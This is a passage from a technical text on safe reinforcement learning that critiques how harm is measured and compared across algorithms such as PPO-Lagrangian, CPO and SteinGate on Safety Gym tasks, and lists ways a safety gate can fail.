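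When danger is rare, most blocks are false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 proposed actions are dangerous, and that the gate blocks 95% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the harmless ones. It blocks 95 dangerous actions and misses 5, but it also blocks 1,998 harmless ones, so fewer than one block in twenty is justified.

### Comparing harm at equal reward and equal steps

An agent that stands still at the fork never falls, so an agent's harm is hard to interpret without its reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight algorithms with harm limits on simulated robot tasks. In one task, a four-legged robot has to reach a series of goals. Two of the algorithms did no harm and earned no reward. CPO did half the permitted harm and earned 30% as much reward as PPO, which ignores harm. Judged by harm alone, CPO was worse than the two algorithms that earned no reward,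 but it was the only one of the three that made progress on the task.

The agents also need to train for the same number of steps, because one that trains longer has more chances to fall. Dividing harm by steps only partly solves this. A robot that takes the bridge on every trip falls once in 20 steps on average. If it pauses for eight steps before each crossing, it falls once in 100 steps, but it still falls on one trip in ten.

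A fairer test is to train each method for the same number of steps at several thresholds or harm weights, then plot total harm against final reward. Each method produces a curve, and the better method causes less harm at the same reward. With only one setting per method, a method may look safer just because its setting is stricter.

### How a single score misleads

Mahajan and colleagues combine safety and learning speed in one number:

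score = 1/(pain² + steps²)

Each quantity is an agent's total divided by the highest total in the comparison, so the worst agent on that quantity has a value of 1. Suppose agent A has 0.4 for pain and 0.5 for steps, while agent B has 0.2 and 0.9. A has the higher score. Adding a baseline that needs three times as many steps as the slowest agent, but causes no more pain than the worst, shrinks all the existing step values to a third.

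| Agent | Pain | Steps | Score | Steps after adding the baseline | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.44 | 0.17 | 5.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.18 | 0.30 | 7.7 |

B now leads, although neither agent has changed. The slow baseline made every difference in steps look small, so pain decides the ranking.

Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by the worst result can favour one quantity over the other. They recommend the score only as a teaching aid and tell readers to judge by the totals for pain and steps. However, they used the score to choose the settings of their flexible agent, so they might have chosen different settings if the worst agent had been different.

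A plot of total pain against total steps avoids the problem, because adding a baseline doesn't move the other points. The plot also shows that A is faster and B is safer. The designer then has to decide how many extra steps the reduction in pain is worth, a tradeoff that is implicit in the score.

### How many trials rare harm requires

If an agent has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This approximates the exact bound used earlier, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 safe crossings, a failure rate of nearly 10% is still plausible. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe crossings. When Zhang and colleagues added their gate to a trained agent and saw no violations in 500 episodes, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.6%.

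Comparing two failure rates takes even more data. Suppose a repair cuts the bridge's failure rate from 10% to 5%. A tester needs about 430 crossings before the repair and 430 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the tester needs about 4,700 before and 4,700 after.

This arithmetic holds only if the failure rate stays the same, so the tester has to freeze the policy first. Even then, 1,000 test trips with one trained policy provide little evidence about the algorithm, which might produce an unsafe policy on its next run.

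Researchers therefore repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run, but they seldom use many. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) used three seeds per task, *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used six, and Mahajan and colleagues used ten. Even if every run goes well, the exact bound on the chance of a bad run is 63% after three seeds, 39% after six and 26% after ten.

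### Safety Gym and its simple baselines

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes while they learn. It has three simulated robots, each of which can be set to reach goals, press buttons or push a box at two levels of difficulty with hazards, making 18 tasks in all. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent can't memorise a safe path. By default, each unsafe step has a cost of 1.

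Ray and colleagues measure the final return, the final cost per episode and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25 per episode, the average training episode stays within the limit when the cost rate is at most 0.025. They acknowledge that a very long run can average away early harm, and that large swings in cost can give the same rate as steady behaviour. Eckel and colleagues propose an additional measure based on the longest unbroken stretches of costly steps.

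Among the methods with a harm limit that Ray and colleagues tested, the simplest are the Lagrangian ones, which adjust their penalty weight λ by this rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (average cost − limit))

where η sets the size of each adjustment. CPO is more elaborate and solves a constrained optimisation problem at every update. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, relative to PPO.

| Method | Final return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
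|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods almost met the limit, but CPO's excess over it was more than half of PPO's, which surprised Ray and colleagues. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) also describes PPO-Lagrangian as simple and better than CPO at satisfying constraints.

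But the Lagrangian agents also achieved much less. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate and return were both about three quarters lower than PPO's, so it caused roughly as much harm per unit of reward. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each caused about 20% less. These ratios are crude because they combine harm over all of training with the final return, but they suggest that much of the apparent safety came from doing less of the task.

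The Lagrangian rule has another weakness at the fork, where the agent's choice flips at a penalty of 30. With a budget of 0.05 falls per trip, the penalty oscillates around 30. If the agent fully adapts after each change, it spends about half its time at twice the permitted fall rate and the other half on the detour. Its average is exactly 0.05 falls per trip, the same as for an agent that steadily takes each route half the time.

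Ji and colleagues extended Safety Gym with more robots, camera-based tasks, tasks for several agents, and speed limits for running robots. In their tests, harm fluctuated more with PPO-Lagrangian than with CPO. But PPO-Lagrangian finished within the harm limit on 14 of 20 navigation tasks, more than any of the other seven algorithms with such a limit. CPO did so on 8, though its average reward was nearly twice that of PPO-Lagrangian.

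A version of the Lagrangian method that also responds to how fast the violation is changing had smaller swings and spent less time far above the limit. This steadier training did not make its final policies safe more often, and they were within the limit on only 9 of the 20 tasks.

Speed limits were much easier to respect. On these tasks, PPO-Lagrangian caused 98% less harm than PPO but earned 45% less reward. Ji and colleagues write that every algorithm with a harm limit met it on these tasks, but their results include four exceptions. In the worst, a humanoid robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian caused 2.38 times the permitted harm.

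Results also depend on how an algorithm is implemented. On one navigation task, three implementations of CPO incurred 1.10, 1.99 and 2.05 times the permitted cost, and their rewards ranged from 28% to 81% of PPO's. A new method can therefore beat a published baseline just because the comparison used a weaker implementation of that baseline.

Simple penalties have also done well against elaborate methods, as with the learned penalty that Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested.

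### Average harm and rare violations

As Tetteh and Fleming's tests of CPO showed, average harm can be within the limit while the worst episodes are far above it. SteinGate addresses this by looking at the whole distribution of costs. Its gate controls learning updates instead of single actions. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares their costs with a reference profile that the designer supplies. The profile specifies how many episodes should cost nothing, how many may reach the limit, and how the remaining costs should be spread. The algorithm then calculates

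U = reference risk + λ × mismatch

where λ now sets how strictly the gate treats deviations from the profile. If U is within the risk budget, the next update improves the reward. Otherwise the update only reduces cost and ignores reward.

Chemingui and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps. They report the share of episodes in the last fifth of training that stayed within the cost limit, and the average return of those episodes alone.

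| Method | PointGoal1: within the limit | Return | CarGoal1: within the limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% | 19.21 | 25.7% | 22.86 |
| EVO | 98.8% | 3.68 | 99.7% | 3.23 |
| Saute | 56.3% | 14.26 | 57.5% | 17.54 |
| Simmer | 85.8% | 12.33 | 69.8% | 15.62 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.77 | 99.8% | 12.65 |

CPO, which limits average cost, broke the limit in about three of every four late episodes, so its high returns describe only the remaining quarter. EVO, which models the extreme end of the cost distribution, was as safe as SteinGate but had much lower returns. EVO's published code left several settings unspecified, and the values Chemingui and colleagues had to choose may have put it at a disadvantage.

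Saute and Simmer include the remaining harm budget in the agent's state. In Chemingui and colleagues' results, both methods earned higher returns than SteinGate on the two tasks in the table, but they also broke the limit far more often. SteinGate earned more than both on two other tasks, where a robot has to follow a circle. These results don't support the paper's statement that SteinGate consistently earned higher returns than Saute and Simmer.

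These figures measure how often an agent exceeded the limit but not by how much. SteinGate's gate doesn't distinguish small violations from large ones either, because it caps each episode's cost at the limit, so a cost of 26 counts the same as a cost of 2,600. The paper also claims that violations are less severe. Its plots of average cost offer some support, but an average can hide one extreme episode. On PointGoal1, a rate of 98.7% leaves about 26 late episodes per run above the limit. Tetteh and Fleming's measure, the average cost of the worst ten episodes in 100, would show how bad those episodes were.

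On these two tasks, the gate has data from only 16 episodes before each update. Even if none of them breaks the limit, the count alone can't rule out a violation rate of up to 17%. SteinGate also uses costs below the limit, so it can react when they drift upwards. It would lose this advantage on the bridge, where each trip is recorded only as a fall or no fall, so there are no intermediate costs to show that a fall is becoming more likely.

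### How a gate fails

The same records help a designer find out why a gate isn't working.

| Failure | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold too low | The gate blocks many actions, harm is near zero and reward stops improving | Raise the threshold, or collect supervised data to reduce the margin for error |
| Threshold too high | Few blocks, and harm occurs while the task policy is in control | Lower the threshold, and check whether discounting makes harm values too small |
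| Harm value flat | Safe and dangerous actions in the same state have nearly equal values | Weaken the conservative term and add examples of both kinds |
| Agent lingers at the boundary | Many harm values lie just below the threshold, with frequent small violations | Leave a margin, keep a harm penalty in the reward and track accumulated risk |
| Gate removed after training | Harm jumps as soon as the gate is off | Keep the gate, or train the task policy to avoid blocked actions |
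| Environment changed | Harm becomes more frequent than the harm values predict | Return to a known safe policy and retrain the harm value on recent data |

A gate may block nearly every action because its threshold is too low or because the harm values are the same for every action. To tell which, the designer has to check whether the values still differ. A threshold of 0.25 separates actions with harm values of 0.30 and 0.20, but no threshold separates actions with equal values.

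SteinGate can get stuck in a similar way, with every update aimed at reducing harm. Chemingui and colleagues explain that either the agent is unsafe or the reference profile is too strict for the environment, and they suggest relaxing the profile if the problem persists. The designer should check the measured harm first, because relaxing the profile would let an unsafe agent do more harm.

An agent that pursues reward tends to move towards the limit, because the most rewarding actions are often just within it. On running tasks with a speed limit, Saute and Simmer often stayed close to the limit and sometimes crossed it. SteinGate also hovered around the limit when Chemingui and colleagues lowered it from 25 to 10.

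Small errors in the harm value matter most near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. An action with a harm value of 0.04 then has a 31% chance of being riskier than the threshold allows, compared with about 2% for an action with a value of 0.01.

Measurements with the gate on can't show what the task policy would do alone, so anyone who plans to remove the gate needs to test the policy without it first, preferably in a simulator. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched off recovery after training, one robot still performed well but another did worse.

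An agent with a long record is slow to detect a change in its environment. Suppose the bridge has failed on 40 of 1,000 crossings, so its harm value is 0.04 and the gate allows it. Then the planks rot and the failure rate rises to 20%. If the agent averages over all crossings, it needs about 67 more crossings, with about 13 falls, before its estimate exceeds the gate's limit of 0.05.

An agent that uses only its last 50 crossings would notice a change in the bridge after one or two extra falls. But even if the bridge hadn't changed, any 50 crossings would have a 32% chance of including three or more falls, enough to close the gate by mistake. Someone then has to arrange occasional supervised test crossings to find out whether the gate can reopen.
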